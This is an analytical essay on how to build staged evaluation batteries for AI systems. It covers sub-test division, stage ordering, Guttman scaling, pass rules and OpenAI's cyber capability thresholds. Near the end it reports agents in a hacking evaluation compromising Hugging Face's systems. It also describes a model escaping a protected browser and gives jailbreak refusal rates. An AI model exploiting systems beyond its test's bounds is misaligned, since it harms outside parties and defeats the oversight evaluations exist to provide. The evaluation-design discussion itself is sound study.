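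The ratings also show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. A set of civil service examination questions was meant to measure logical reasoning, but answering them also required several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one. A battery built from existing tests, one per ability, is likely to have the same faults.

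Zhou and colleagues think that human categories such as working memory and processing speed reveal little about AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, give those two domains a fifth of the total score. Both positions have some merit. A machine's speed depends heavily on its hardware, which has little to do with its intelligence. But a slow answer can be useless whatever the cause, for example in a self-driving car.

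One of the 18 scales is social. It covers reasoning about what others believe, want, intend and feel, but only about 300 questions were useful for measuring it, so Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the results. None of the scales is moral. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors is enthusiastic about extending the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. This may not be straightforward, because the scales rely on questions that demand more being harder to get right. Telling an unwelcome truth is not always harder than lying in that sense, since an agent may lie even when it knows exactly what honesty requires.

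### By the purpose of the evaluation

In *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods*, Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) think that different questions about an AI need different tests. Their General IQ tests whether AI can surpass people, so it treats machines, humans and animals as equals. Service IQ measures how well a product serves its users. Value IQ measures how much service the buyer gets for the money.

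Both the General and the Service scale have four categories, which correspond to taking in knowledge, mastering it, creating something new with it and giving it out. The evaluator scores each item in a category, multiplies the score by a weight and adds up the results. On the General scale, a mastery item might be a multiplication problem, and a creation item might be making up a story from the words "sky", "rainbow", "panda", "mountain" and "hunter". The Service scale includes practical items, such as whether a device can find a place to recharge or tell its owner from a stranger. Value IQ is the Service IQ divided by the price and multiplied by 100.

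Liu and colleagues report a General IQ of 97 for 18-year-olds, 55.5 for six-year-olds, 47.28 for Google and 23.94 for Siri. These scores deserve little weight. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) describes the original test as covering 50 search engines and three human subjects, so the score for six-year-olds may come from a single child. The later paper also claims that AI systems improved greatly between 2014 and 2016, yet its tables give the same scores for both years.

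Liu and colleagues assign compliance with law and ethics to Service IQ rather than General IQ. They regard it as a constraint on products that serve people, with no bearing on whether machines are cleverer than humans. They list it among the main features of the Service scale, but no item on the scale tests it. The nearest items are whether a product protects its user from danger and whether it can learn new rules, including ethical ones, so a product could do both and still cheat a stranger on its owner's behalf.

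The price formula can also raise a robot's score when its manufacturer removes features that protect users. A care robot with a Service IQ of 60 and a price of 2,000 dollars has a Value IQ of 3. If removing those features lowered its Service IQ to 50 and its price to 1,000 dollars, its Value IQ would rise to 5. The formula might help someone choose between two loudspeakers, but it is a poor way to assess anything that can hurt people.

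### What would show that a division is right

The table compares the proposals, with Hromada's for reference.

| Proposal | Basis of division | Number of parts | Moral or social part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hromada | Human abilities, after Gardner | 9 types | Moral and emotional types |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human abilities, after CHC | 10 domains | Theory of mind (2%); nothing moral |
| *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | Human abilities, after CHC | 5 domains | None |
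| Burnell and colleagues | Human faculties | 10 faculties | Social cognition; nothing moral |
| Mueller's cognitive decathlon | Events | A set of tasks | None in its stated aims |
| *I-athlon* | Events | A series of events | None among its requirements |
| Zhou and colleagues | Demands of each question | 18 scales | One social scale; nothing moral |
| Liu and colleagues | Purpose of the evaluation | 3 IQs | Law and ethics, under Service IQ |

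Competence can be divided in many ways, and one sign of a good division would be that scores on its sub-tests vary independently. If every agent scored the same on two sub-tests, the battery could drop one without losing information. Separate sub-tests should also predict different things. A driving examiner tests both eyesight and knowledge of the rules because they help to prevent different accidents.

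There is some evidence that the sub-tests measure independent abilities. GPT-5 gained six points over GPT-4 in mathematics and none in memory storage, though these are only two models from one company. Zhou and colleagues found better evidence in 15 models. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Abilities that respond to different design changes are probably worth testing separately. Scores on the social scale also improved in the step-by-step models, so the scale may not be fully separate from reasoning.

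A low score in one sub-test can also come from a weakness that another sub-test measures. Several of the speed tasks in *A Definition of AGI* involve images or sound, which GPT-5 handles slowly, so its 3% for speed is partly a second penalty for its vision and hearing. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that isolate one faculty, which would help, but many useful tasks need several at once. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and memory.

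Factor analysis could in principle settle how many separate abilities machines have, as it more or less did for people. But the population of machines keeps changing, so a division that fits one year's models may not fit the next year's. Zhou and colleagues point out that two such analyses of language models, only months apart, found different factors. They avoid this problem by measuring each model separately, and instead check whether their scales overlap across the questions. Most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations, and the only two above 0.8 both involved the scale for learning and abstraction. This shows that questions make different combinations of demands, but not that agents have separate abilities.

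Evidence from prediction gives less support to a long list of sub-tests. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success almost as well as all 18, so most of the scales add little when forecasting answers to existing benchmark questions. The other scales may still be useful, because a scale can't improve predictions about social situations if hardly any of the questions involve one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each of their ten faculties relates to performance in real work, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts which jobs AI will take over.

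A moral sub-test should meet the same standard. Suppose two travel-booking agents score equally on reasoning, knowledge and social cognition, but one scores much higher on the moral test. If only that agent tells customers about a cheaper flight when its owner would earn more from a more expensive one, the moral test has measured something the other sub-tests did not. None of these proposals reports such a comparison, not even Hromada's, the only one with a separate moral sub-test.

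## What puts the stages in order

A designer who splits competence into sub-tests must also decide their order. Sometimes the order makes no difference, as when a doctor can check a patient's hearing and eyesight in either order and get the same results. In other batteries, the order reflects a belief that any agent that passes a later stage could also pass all the earlier ones. If that belief is correct, an evaluator can stop at the first failure, because the agent would fail the later stages too. If it is wrong, an evaluator who stops there could miss later stages the agent would pass, and one who skips ahead could miss earlier stages it would fail. Designers may also choose an order for convenience, such as putting cheap or safe tests first.

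Designers have used at least five criteria to put stages in order, and some are much better grounds for this belief than others.

### Breadth of likeness to humans

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, orders tests by how much of a human being a machine has to match.

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 ("toy") | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in writing |
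| T3 | Also everything a person can do with senses and a body |
| T4 | Also the internal workings, including those of the brain |
| T5 | Every physical respect, including the material |

He orders the levels this way because each one leaves fewer possible designs than the one before. Very different machines can play good chess, so a chess program reveals little about how people play it. A machine that does everything people do must play chess with the same equipment it uses for gossip and cooking, and far fewer designs could do that.

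From T2 upwards, the levels form a sequence because each includes the one before. A robot that can do everything a person does can also write letters. This order comes from how the levels are defined, not from any fact about machines. For example, if T4 covered only internal workings, a newborn baby would pass it but fail T2.

Harnad doubts that a machine could reach T2 without much of T3. A pen pal might enclose a blue object and ask for an opinion on it, and even ordinary letters draw on a life of seeing and handling things. He also requires a machine to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime if necessary, and calls fooling 70% of people on one occasion scientifically meaningless. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he again classed partial success as a toy. Language models seem to show that a machine can converse without a body, but by this standard even GPT-4.5, despite its success in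 Jones and Bergen's games, is still at t1 with the chess programs. Because the order leaves such different machines on its lowest level, it is little help in choosing between them.

Harnad thinks that T4 and T5 ask too much. He imagines learning that nine friends of forty years are man-made. Three have internal workings unlike ours, three have the right workings in synthetic materials, and three are biological. He asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none. *Towards a theory of consciousness* objects that even T3 is inherently anthropomorphic, since it gives a robot no credit for abilities such as navigating by sonar. Harnad allows a separate hierarchy for each species, but a bat hierarchy would still rank machines by their resemblance to bats.

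### Difficulty of imitation

In *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Strathearn and Ma start with whatever is easiest to imitate. Their test for androids (robots that look human) has four five-minute stages, in which a judge compares a robot, or part of one, with a person.

1. **Appearance.** The judge inspects still features, such as a robotic mouth beside a human one, down to the wrinkles and blemishes.
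2. **Movement.** The judge calls out commands such as "smile" or "wave". The human sets off motor noises so that the sound doesn't give the robot away.
3. **Speech.** The judge plays a game of guess-the-animal with both and rates their voices and lip movements.
4. **Embodied intelligence.** The judge discusses a topic with both, and the robot must control its own face, voice and gestures.

Strathearn and Ma argue that a still face is easier to copy than a moving one, and that the mind is the hardest to copy. In the World Economic Forum's *Can machines think?*, one of the designers also tells a general audience that each stage is more difficult than the last.

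Difficulty changes with technology. Strathearn and Ma thought it futile to compare whole robots with a living person because the differences were so apparent, but language models have since passed for human in Jones and Bergen's typed conversations. Strathearn and Ma's last stage is harder than typed chat largely because the robot also needs a convincing face and voice. A designer today might rank conversation as the easiest of the four abilities and skin as the hardest.

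The stages are cumulative, so appearance still counts at stage two, and a robot that passes stage four has met every earlier requirement. This would be true in any order, including one that began with conversation and then added voice, movement and appearance. The cumulative design is therefore not a reason to put appearance first. It also has the drawback that a witty robot may fail for its rubbery skin before anyone has heard it talk.

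Strathearn and Ma let a hidden person supply the robot's voice at stage three because synthetic speech was still unconvincing. A robot can pass stage three this way, but it must speak without that help before it can go on to stage four.

The World Economic Forum article also assumes that an eye and a mouth that pass separately should pass together, as long as they look like parts of the same body. This seems optimistic, since each could look real and the two could still move out of sync in a smile.

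### Human development

Another approach is to test a machine's abilities in the order in which children acquire them. The usual model is Jean Piaget's four stages, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists with approximate ages. In the sensorimotor stage, up to 18 months, infants begin higher mental activity. In the pre-operational stage, from two to seven, children can think about things that are not in front of them. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to 11, they can work through a situation without acting it out. In the formal operational stage, from 12 to 15, they can think abstractly and test hypotheses by deduction.

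Piaget found a similar progression in how children treat rules when he watched Swiss children play marbles. The youngest handled the marbles with no goal. Older children copied the way others played, often wrongly and without knowing the reasons for the rules. Later they coordinated their play under shared rules, and finally they understood how players can legitimately change the rules. Hromada (2015), in *Narrative fostering of morality in artificial agents*, takes this progression as a model for machines and suggests that anyone who wants to simulate it may have to consider the order in which an agent hears moral stories. This concerns the order of teaching, and an examiner could still test the results in any order.

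Piaget's order is a weak guide to testing because even children don't develop in a single sequence. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) reports that current theories describe development as overlapping, nonlinear and different from one area to another. For example, a four-year-old may know a great deal about dinosaurs but reason poorly about quantities.

There is even less reason to expect machines to follow this order. Children handle objects long before they can read about them, whereas a language model begins with text. If a ten-year-old doesn't understand that a hidden toy still exists, the child's development has gone seriously wrong, but a language model may make the same mistake only because its training included few examples of hidden objects.

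### Prerequisites

A designer can also put one skill before another because the later skill uses it. Long division comes after subtraction for this reason. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* sorts the abilities of language models into three layers, based on prerequisites and the order of human development. It places understanding language above memory, for example, because a reader has to remember the start of a story to make sense of the end. It does not claim that language models develop in the human order.

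Language models themselves provide a small example. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) recounts five stages that earlier researchers found in the training of one such model. The model first learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) often follow each other, and then longer patterns. Next it formed "previous-token heads", components that record at each token which token came before it. After that came "induction heads", which continue a sequence that has already appeared. Having read "Anna Petrova" once, a model with induction heads can see "Anna" again and predict "Petrova". On the standard account, it finds the right place to copy from by using the record that the previous-token heads made, so the later component needs the earlier one. (The researchers didn't determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage.)

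This criterion assumes that there is no other way to acquire the later skill, which may be true of people but not of machines. For example, a human assistant who couldn't store new memories could hardly do the job, but GPT-5 can partly make up for the same weakness by rereading a record of earlier work.

Prerequisites also rarely fix a single order for all the stages. Solving an arithmetic word problem takes both reading and addition, but neither skill requires the other. A designer can test reading before or after addition, as long as both come before the word problem.

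Prerequisites have the advantage that researchers can check them. If one skill depends on another, disabling the earlier skill should damage the later one. This is much easier to do to a machine than to a person.

### Independence

In *Turing Test and the Practice of Law*, Eliot (2020) matches Turing tests to a legal AI system's degree of independence. He uses seven levels, loosely modelled on those for self-driving cars.

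| Level | System | Judge | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | From paper files to advanced assistance | No test applies | None |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Preferably a legal expert | "Notable" |
| 4 | Autonomous in one area of law | An expert in that area | Pass for that area only |
| 5 | Autonomous in all areas | Several experts | Full pass |
| 6 | Superhuman | The world's top experts | "Exemplary" pass |

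Level 5 truly comes after level 4, because a system that can handle every area of law can handle tax law. The order of the other levels is less certain. A tester has to decide which level a system belongs to before choosing the test, although the test is supposed to help establish the level. At level 6, Eliot worries that the testers would be less able than the system. A system far better than the best lawyers would also reveal that it isn't human. He calls the grid a "strawman variant", a first attempt for others to revise.

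If the levels describe how much independence people grant a system, rather than what it can manage alone, their order is only a policy. A law firm might let a poor system send letters without review and keep a good one under supervision. Granting independence gradually makes sense because a supervisor can catch mistakes, but a system's permissions are not evidence of its skill.

### Checking an order with a Guttman scale

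In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman developed a method that can test whether an order is a true sequence. On a perfect Guttman scale, an agent's total score shows exactly which stages it passed. For example, if there are four stages, an agent that scores 2 must have passed stages one and two.

Suppose five agents take all four stages, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Score | Errors |
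|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Agent E breaks the order. The errors in the table follow the Goodenough–Edwards rule, which compares each agent's results with the pattern that its score predicts and counts every mismatch. E scored 3, so it should have passed the first three stages and failed the fourth. It failed stage one and passed stage four, which makes two errors. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of results that fit:

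1 − errors ÷ (agents × stages) = 1 − 2 ÷ 20 = 0.90

By convention, researchers accept a scale if its coefficient is at least 0.90. A more lenient rule defines the number of errors as the fewest results that would have to change to give a permissible pattern. Changing E's first result is enough, so under this rule there is one error and the coefficient is 0.95. A coefficient therefore means little unless the researchers say how they counted errors.

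Both figures hide a serious fault. Only A and E passed stage four, and E failed stage one, so an evaluator who assumed that agents that passed stage four had mastered stage one would be wrong about one of the two. The coefficient is high because it also counts results that would fit any order of the stages, such as A's four passes.

A standard correction doesn't catch the fault either. Guessing the more common result at each stage would get 14 of the 20 results right, or 0.70. The scale raises this to 0.90, which is two-thirds of the possible improvement and above the usual minimum of 0.60.

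Longer batteries can hide even more violations of the order. Suppose a designer fixes the order of ten stages in advance, and half of the agents fail only the first stage while the rest pass everything. Each agent that fails has two errors out of ten and the others have none, so the coefficient is again 0.90, even though half of the agents that passed the last stage failed the first. It is safer to count, for each pair of stages, the agents that passed the later one and failed the earlier one.

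The method works only if every agent takes every stage. If testing had stopped at the first failure, E would have left after stage one with a score of 0, and the results would have formed a perfect scale no matter how bad the order was. Cumulative stages have the same effect, because a robot with an unconvincing face fails all four stages of the android test by definition.

Even if agents took every stage separately and the results formed a perfect scale, in which every agent that passed a stage also passed all the earlier ones, this would only show which stages were harder for those agents. It wouldn't show that the later stages depend on the earlier ones.

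### Whether AI systems follow the human order

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, compared AI systems with Piaget's order. They tested 230 models that handle both images and text, using 1,503 questions about 12 abilities. They assigned these abilities to three of Piaget's stages, treating the pre-operational stage as a transition with no distinct abilities. To test object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, a question might use a video in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then shuffles them. The model has to say where the ball is.

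The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the abilities. The models are two from OpenAI and one open model, InternVL3-78B.

| Ability | Stage | Humans | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 | 74 |
| Seeing what others see | Concrete operational | 92 | 43 | 55 | 74 |
| Conservation of quantity | Concrete operational | 89 | 70 | 78 | 77 |
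| Knowing what others want | Formal operational | 82 | 85 | 88 | 35 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 88 | 78 | 85 | 58 |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 92 | 97 | 98 | 92 |
| Mean of all 12 abilities | | 87 | 69 | 75 | 68 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities that people develop late and badly on those that people develop early. The complete scores they print for 30 models support this. With a pass mark of 75%, 25 of the models would pass tool use and none would pass object permanence. With a pass mark of 60%, 20 would still pass tool use and fail object permanence. With either pass mark, most of the models would show the same pattern as Agent E.

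The result depends partly on which stage Li and colleagues assigned to each ability. They put tool use in the last stage, which is an odd choice because toddlers use spoons. If mechanical reasoning replaces tool use, only six models pass it at 75% while failing object permanence.

Seven of the 30 models show a different pattern. Like InternVL3-78B, they are fairly good at working out what others see but score only 24% to 35% on what others want. All seven do worse on average in the formal stage than in the sensorimotor stage. Six of the seven are listed as reasoning models, so their scores on what others see are hard to reconcile with the statement by Li and colleagues that models trained to reason step by step were worse at taking another's perspective. The table may contain an error. If the scores are right, the models don't all share the same reversed order.

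Li and colleagues also found that scores on object permanence, continuity and spatial understanding correlated only weakly with scores on most of the later abilities. They take this as a sign that the early abilities don't support the later ones, but a weak correlation can't establish that. Suppose 90 of 100 agents have an early skill, and 10 of those 90 also have a later skill that depends on it. No agent has the later skill alone, yet the correlation is only 0.11. Counting the agents that have only the later skill is a better check. Most of the 12 abilities did predict scores on other public benchmarks, so the early ones may still matter for some purposes.

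How well the questions measured the abilities is also uncertain. A prompt that explained the concept raised accuracy by more than 6%, so some models may have had knowledge that they didn't use. Some correct answers may have come from familiarity. When Li and colleagues altered 45 of the questions so that the opposite answer became correct, almost no model did equally well on both versions. *BabyVision* (2026) also notes that young children can trace a path through a picture before they can describe it, so a test that accepts only answers in words may underestimate what a machine can see.

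More recent models show a similar unevenness in a test that uses only text. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task about other people's minds. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the models were making a consistent mistake, perhaps by answering from their own point of view. They had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

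One result fits an order based on prerequisites. Models were about 15% less accurate on some harder false-belief tasks, including those about what one person thinks another believes, than on simple questions about what one person believes. But Tong and colleagues also found surprising gaps between tasks that look alike. Models averaged about 95% on one test of desires and about 60% on another, which measures whether they understand that people have different tastes in food.

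These studies tested finished models, so they can't show the order in which the models learned. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) follows a vision model called BabyZWM through its training. The model's judgement of depth and grasp of simple physics improved steeply and peaked early, while its ability to track motion and separate objects improved throughout. According to the paper, these differences partly reflect how hard each test was and how it was scored. A proper comparison with the order in infants would therefore need matching tests for children and models.

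There is some evidence on the other side. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes parallels between how children and language models learn, and suggests that the structure of language may force any learner along a similar path. For example, models produced more complex language when researchers asked them to play older children, with a spurt between the simulated ages of one and two. This is weak support, because a trained model's imitation of a two-year-old shows what it has learned about how two-year-olds talk, not what it learned first. Evidence from training, such as the appearance of previous-token heads before induction heads, is more relevant, but it concerns small mechanisms rather than anything a battery would test.

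### Which orders are true sequences

Only inclusion and prerequisites can make an order a true sequence. Inclusion guarantees the order but is uninformative about the agents. Anyone who passes a test in all areas of law would pass in tax law, and a designer can get the same guarantee with any list of abilities by making the stages cumulative. Researchers can learn more about the agents from prerequisites, but they have to establish them for the kind of agent they are testing. The results for object permanence show how badly prerequisites found in humans can mislead researchers who test other agents.

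Ordering the stages by difficulty, human development or independence is convenient and can be useful. An engineer may want to fix a robot's face before its gestures, and a hospital may want to know which age group a machine resembles. But an evaluator who uses one of these orders should still test an agent on the later stages if it fails an early one, unless there is another reason to stop, such as danger.

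The same battery can contain both kinds of order. The travel-booking agent has to understand a customer's message before it can book the right flight, so the comprehension test belongs before the booking test. The order of the arithmetic and tact tests that follow is a matter of convenience, because the agent could pass either one and fail the other.

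## How stage results become a verdict

A pass rule turns an agent's test results into a decision. A conjunctive rule requires the agent to pass every test. A compensatory rule, such as an average, lets a strong result make up for a weak one. Under a stop-at-first-failure rule, the agent takes the tests in order and stops as soon as it fails one.

### Passing every test

A conjunctive rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose a fit agent, meaning one that deserves to pass, has a 95% chance of passing each of nine tests. It sometimes fails because a judge has a bad day or the questions happen to suit it badly. If the results are independent, so that failing one test makes failing another no more likely, its chance of passing all nine is

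0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

A fit agent would therefore fail the battery more than a third of the time. An unfit agent with an even chance of passing each test would pass all nine with probability 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. So the rule rejects nearly all unfit agents, but also many fit ones. For the fit agent to pass the whole battery 95% of the time, its failure rate on each test would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 176. Tests that rely on human judges are unlikely to be that consistent.

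More tests make the problem worse. Under Hromada's meta-modular rule, which has 511 tests and combinations, the same agent would pass about once in 240 billion attempts if the results were independent.

A designer can relax the rule in several ways. The table shows what happens to the two agents, again assuming independent results.

| Rule | Fit agent passes | Unfit agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tests | 63% | 0.2% |
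| All nine, with one resit allowed on each | 98% | 7.5% |
| At least eight of the nine | 93% | 2.0% |
| The moral test and at least seven of the other eight | 90% | 1.8% |

Resits let through most of the fit agents that would otherwise fail, but they also let through nearly 40 times as many unfit agents as would pass without them. Somebody also has to limit the number of attempts, because a developer can easily rerun a program. An unfit agent that took the whole battery 100 times would have about an 18% chance of passing at least once. Requiring eight passes out of nine is a reasonable compromise unless the one failure is in the moral test. Making that test compulsory lowers the fit agent's chance of passing by only about three percentage points.

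In practice, the results are unlikely to be independent. A good imitator, for example, has an advantage in all nine of Hromada's tests. The fit agent would pass all nine 95% of the time if it always failed either every test or none, but only 55% of the time if it never failed more than one.

Correlation can help an unfit agent much more. Suppose one panel judges all nine tests and is equally likely to be lenient throughout or strict throughout. The unfit agent passes each test with probability 0.9 before a lenient panel and 0.1 before a strict one. Its overall chance of passing each test is still 50%, but it now passes all nine about 19% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as it would if the tests were independent. An evaluator who multiplied the pass rates together would badly overestimate the protection nine tests give.

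### Averaging the scores

Suppose agents take nine tests, each scored out of 100, and need an average of 75 to pass. An agent that scores 90 on eight tests and 0 on the ninth averages 80, the same as an agent that scores 80 on every test, so both pass. If the agent books flights, a zero in music hardly matters. But if the zero is in moral competence, the agent might be excellent at finding cheap fares and also willing to charge the customer twice.

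Giving the moral test more weight is of limited help. An agent with full marks elsewhere and a zero on the moral test still reaches the pass mark of 75 unless the moral test counts for more than a quarter of the total. Even at a weight of 26%, an agent with full marks elsewhere could pass with a moral score of 4 out of 100.

Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the nine scores and takes the ninth root. A single zero makes the result zero. But if the agent with eight scores of 90 gets 10 on the ninth test, its result is about 70, so high scores can still offset a very poor one. It is simpler to set a minimum mark for any test that is too important to allow this.

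Minimum marks have a drawback too. If the minimum is 60 on every test, an agent with eight perfect scores and a 59 fails, while an agent that scores 60 on all nine passes. The driving licence avoids some of this unfairness by combining totals with minimums. The theory paper usually adds up marks across its questions, so a learner can get a few wrong but must still pass both the theory and practical tests. A battery for agents could average the abilities that can replace one another, such as remembering a fact and looking it up quickly. It would keep a separate minimum for honesty, because skill at booking flights can't make up for dishonesty.

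### When the order makes no difference

A stop-at-first-failure rule passes the same agents as a conjunctive rule, which requires an agent to pass every test. An agent that would fail at least one test is rejected in any order, because it either reaches that test or fails another one first, and every other agent passes. The order therefore can't change the verdict, as long as taking one test doesn't affect the results of the others.

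Taking one test sometimes affects the result of a later one. A robot might damage its hand in a movement test and then fail a piano test, or an agent with a good memory might learn in one conversation what the judges like to hear and use it in the next. With software, evaluators can often prevent this by giving each test to a fresh copy of the program that remembers nothing of the other tests, an option they don't have with people.

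An evaluator who averages the results can rarely stop testing after one bad result. Suppose an agent needs an average of 75 over nine tests, each marked out of 100, which is 675 marks in total. It could still score 800 after one zero and 700 after two, so it could pass until it got a third.

### What the order does change

Testing stops as soon as the agent fails a test, which saves money. If *p* is the agent's chance of passing each test, it takes an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*⁸ tests, or 7.4 for the fit agent and 2.0 for the unfit one.

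If the tests differ in price, evaluators save the most by starting with cheap tests that many agents fail. When the tests are independent, evaluators can find the cheapest order by dividing each test's cost by the share of agents that fail it, then running the tests from the lowest result to the highest. Suppose a questionnaire costs $10 and 20% of agents fail it, while a robot trial costs $1,000 and half fail it. The results are 50 and 2,000, so the questionnaire should come first. Only the 80% of agents that pass it then take the trial, so the average cost per agent is $10 plus 80% of $1,000, or $810. In the opposite order, it would be $1,005.

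The order also determines which agents take a dangerous test. Every agent takes it if it comes first, but if it comes last of nine, the unfit agent reaches it only 0.4% of the time and the fit agent 66% of the time. Tests of software can be dangerous too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts how agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before anyone had reached a verdict on the agents.

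The order also matters if a partial pass earns the agent something. Suppose a travel-booking agent may read customers' messages once it passes a comprehension test, reserve flights once it passes a booking test, and spend money once it passes a moral test. An agent that fails only the moral test fails the battery in any order, but in this order it may still read messages and reserve flights. If the moral test came first, it would have no permissions.

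### People who would fail

One objection to conjunctive batteries is that many people would fail them. A deaf-blind person could fail Hromada's visual and musical tests, and perhaps the linguistic one if the questions came only as speech or as text on a screen. People without a disability would fail too. If 95% of adults passed each of nine independent tests, 37% would still fail at least one, and it would be strange to conclude that they aren't autonomous.

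One reply is that a person may fail a test because of how it is administered. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Doctors made the same assumption about Scott Routley until brain scans showed he could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things. Both would have scored zero on a standard test, even though they understood what people said to them.

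Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose keeping the task the same and adapting the interface to whoever takes it. A fair interface must not add information about the task or hide any. For example, an examiner could give a deaf-blind candidate a reasoning problem in braille, but not with a raised diagram that reveals half the answer. They also suggest that a more universal test should look for the configuration in which the subject does best. That would have helped Allatt, but trying many interfaces also gives a weak candidate more chances to pass by luck, as resits do.

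This reply works well for language, reasoning and moral judgement, which people can exercise through different senses. It works less well for tests of a particular sense. For example, an examiner who lets a blind candidate feel a sculpture instead of looking at a painting is no longer testing sight.

Another reply is to include only the sub-tests that the purpose requires. Pilots need an eyesight test because they have to see the runway, but translators may not need one. Someone who fails the test can't work as a pilot but doesn't lose any rights. So the objection has little force against a licence for a particular job, provided the job needs every ability tested.

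The objection is much stronger against Hromada's proposal, since people have civil rights whatever their abilities. If he answered that passing the battery is only one way to earn rights, he would have to offer another way for machines that might deserve rights and still fail.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers also use staged rules in their safety frameworks, but they test models for dangerous abilities, and a high result leads to restrictions instead of a licence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, the thresholds work roughly as follows.

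| Level | What the model can do | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, *or* automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development, and safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, *or* devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what these must achieve |

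The levels are close to a true sequence, because a model that meets the definition of Critical would almost certainly meet the definition of High as well.

Either of the two abilities is enough to reach a level, so adding tests raises the chance of reaching it, the opposite of what happens under a conjunctive rule. If nine independent tests each had an even chance of revealing a dangerous ability, at least one would reveal it 99.8% of the time. But if each test also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 37% of harmless models would set off at least one. Accepting these false alarms is sensible when missing a danger would be much worse. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

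OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, but a group of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendations. This lets the group allow for a flawed test, but outsiders can't work out the verdict from the scores. They can't work out the verdict on the safeguards either. A commentator complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance would suffice at the High level.

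### From High to Critical

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

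The evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen the material, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The definition requires success against "many" systems, so somebody had to judge that these examples were enough.

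The threshold did slow OpenAI down, but the company was also interpreting and rewriting the rule it had to obey. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after new safety requirements were in place and four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

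OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once in about six cases out of ten. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and initially limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers.

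These extra layers, like the nine tests, help less when their failures are correlated. If four layers each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, together they would let through one attack in 10,000. If the same attacks got past all four, they would let through one in ten.

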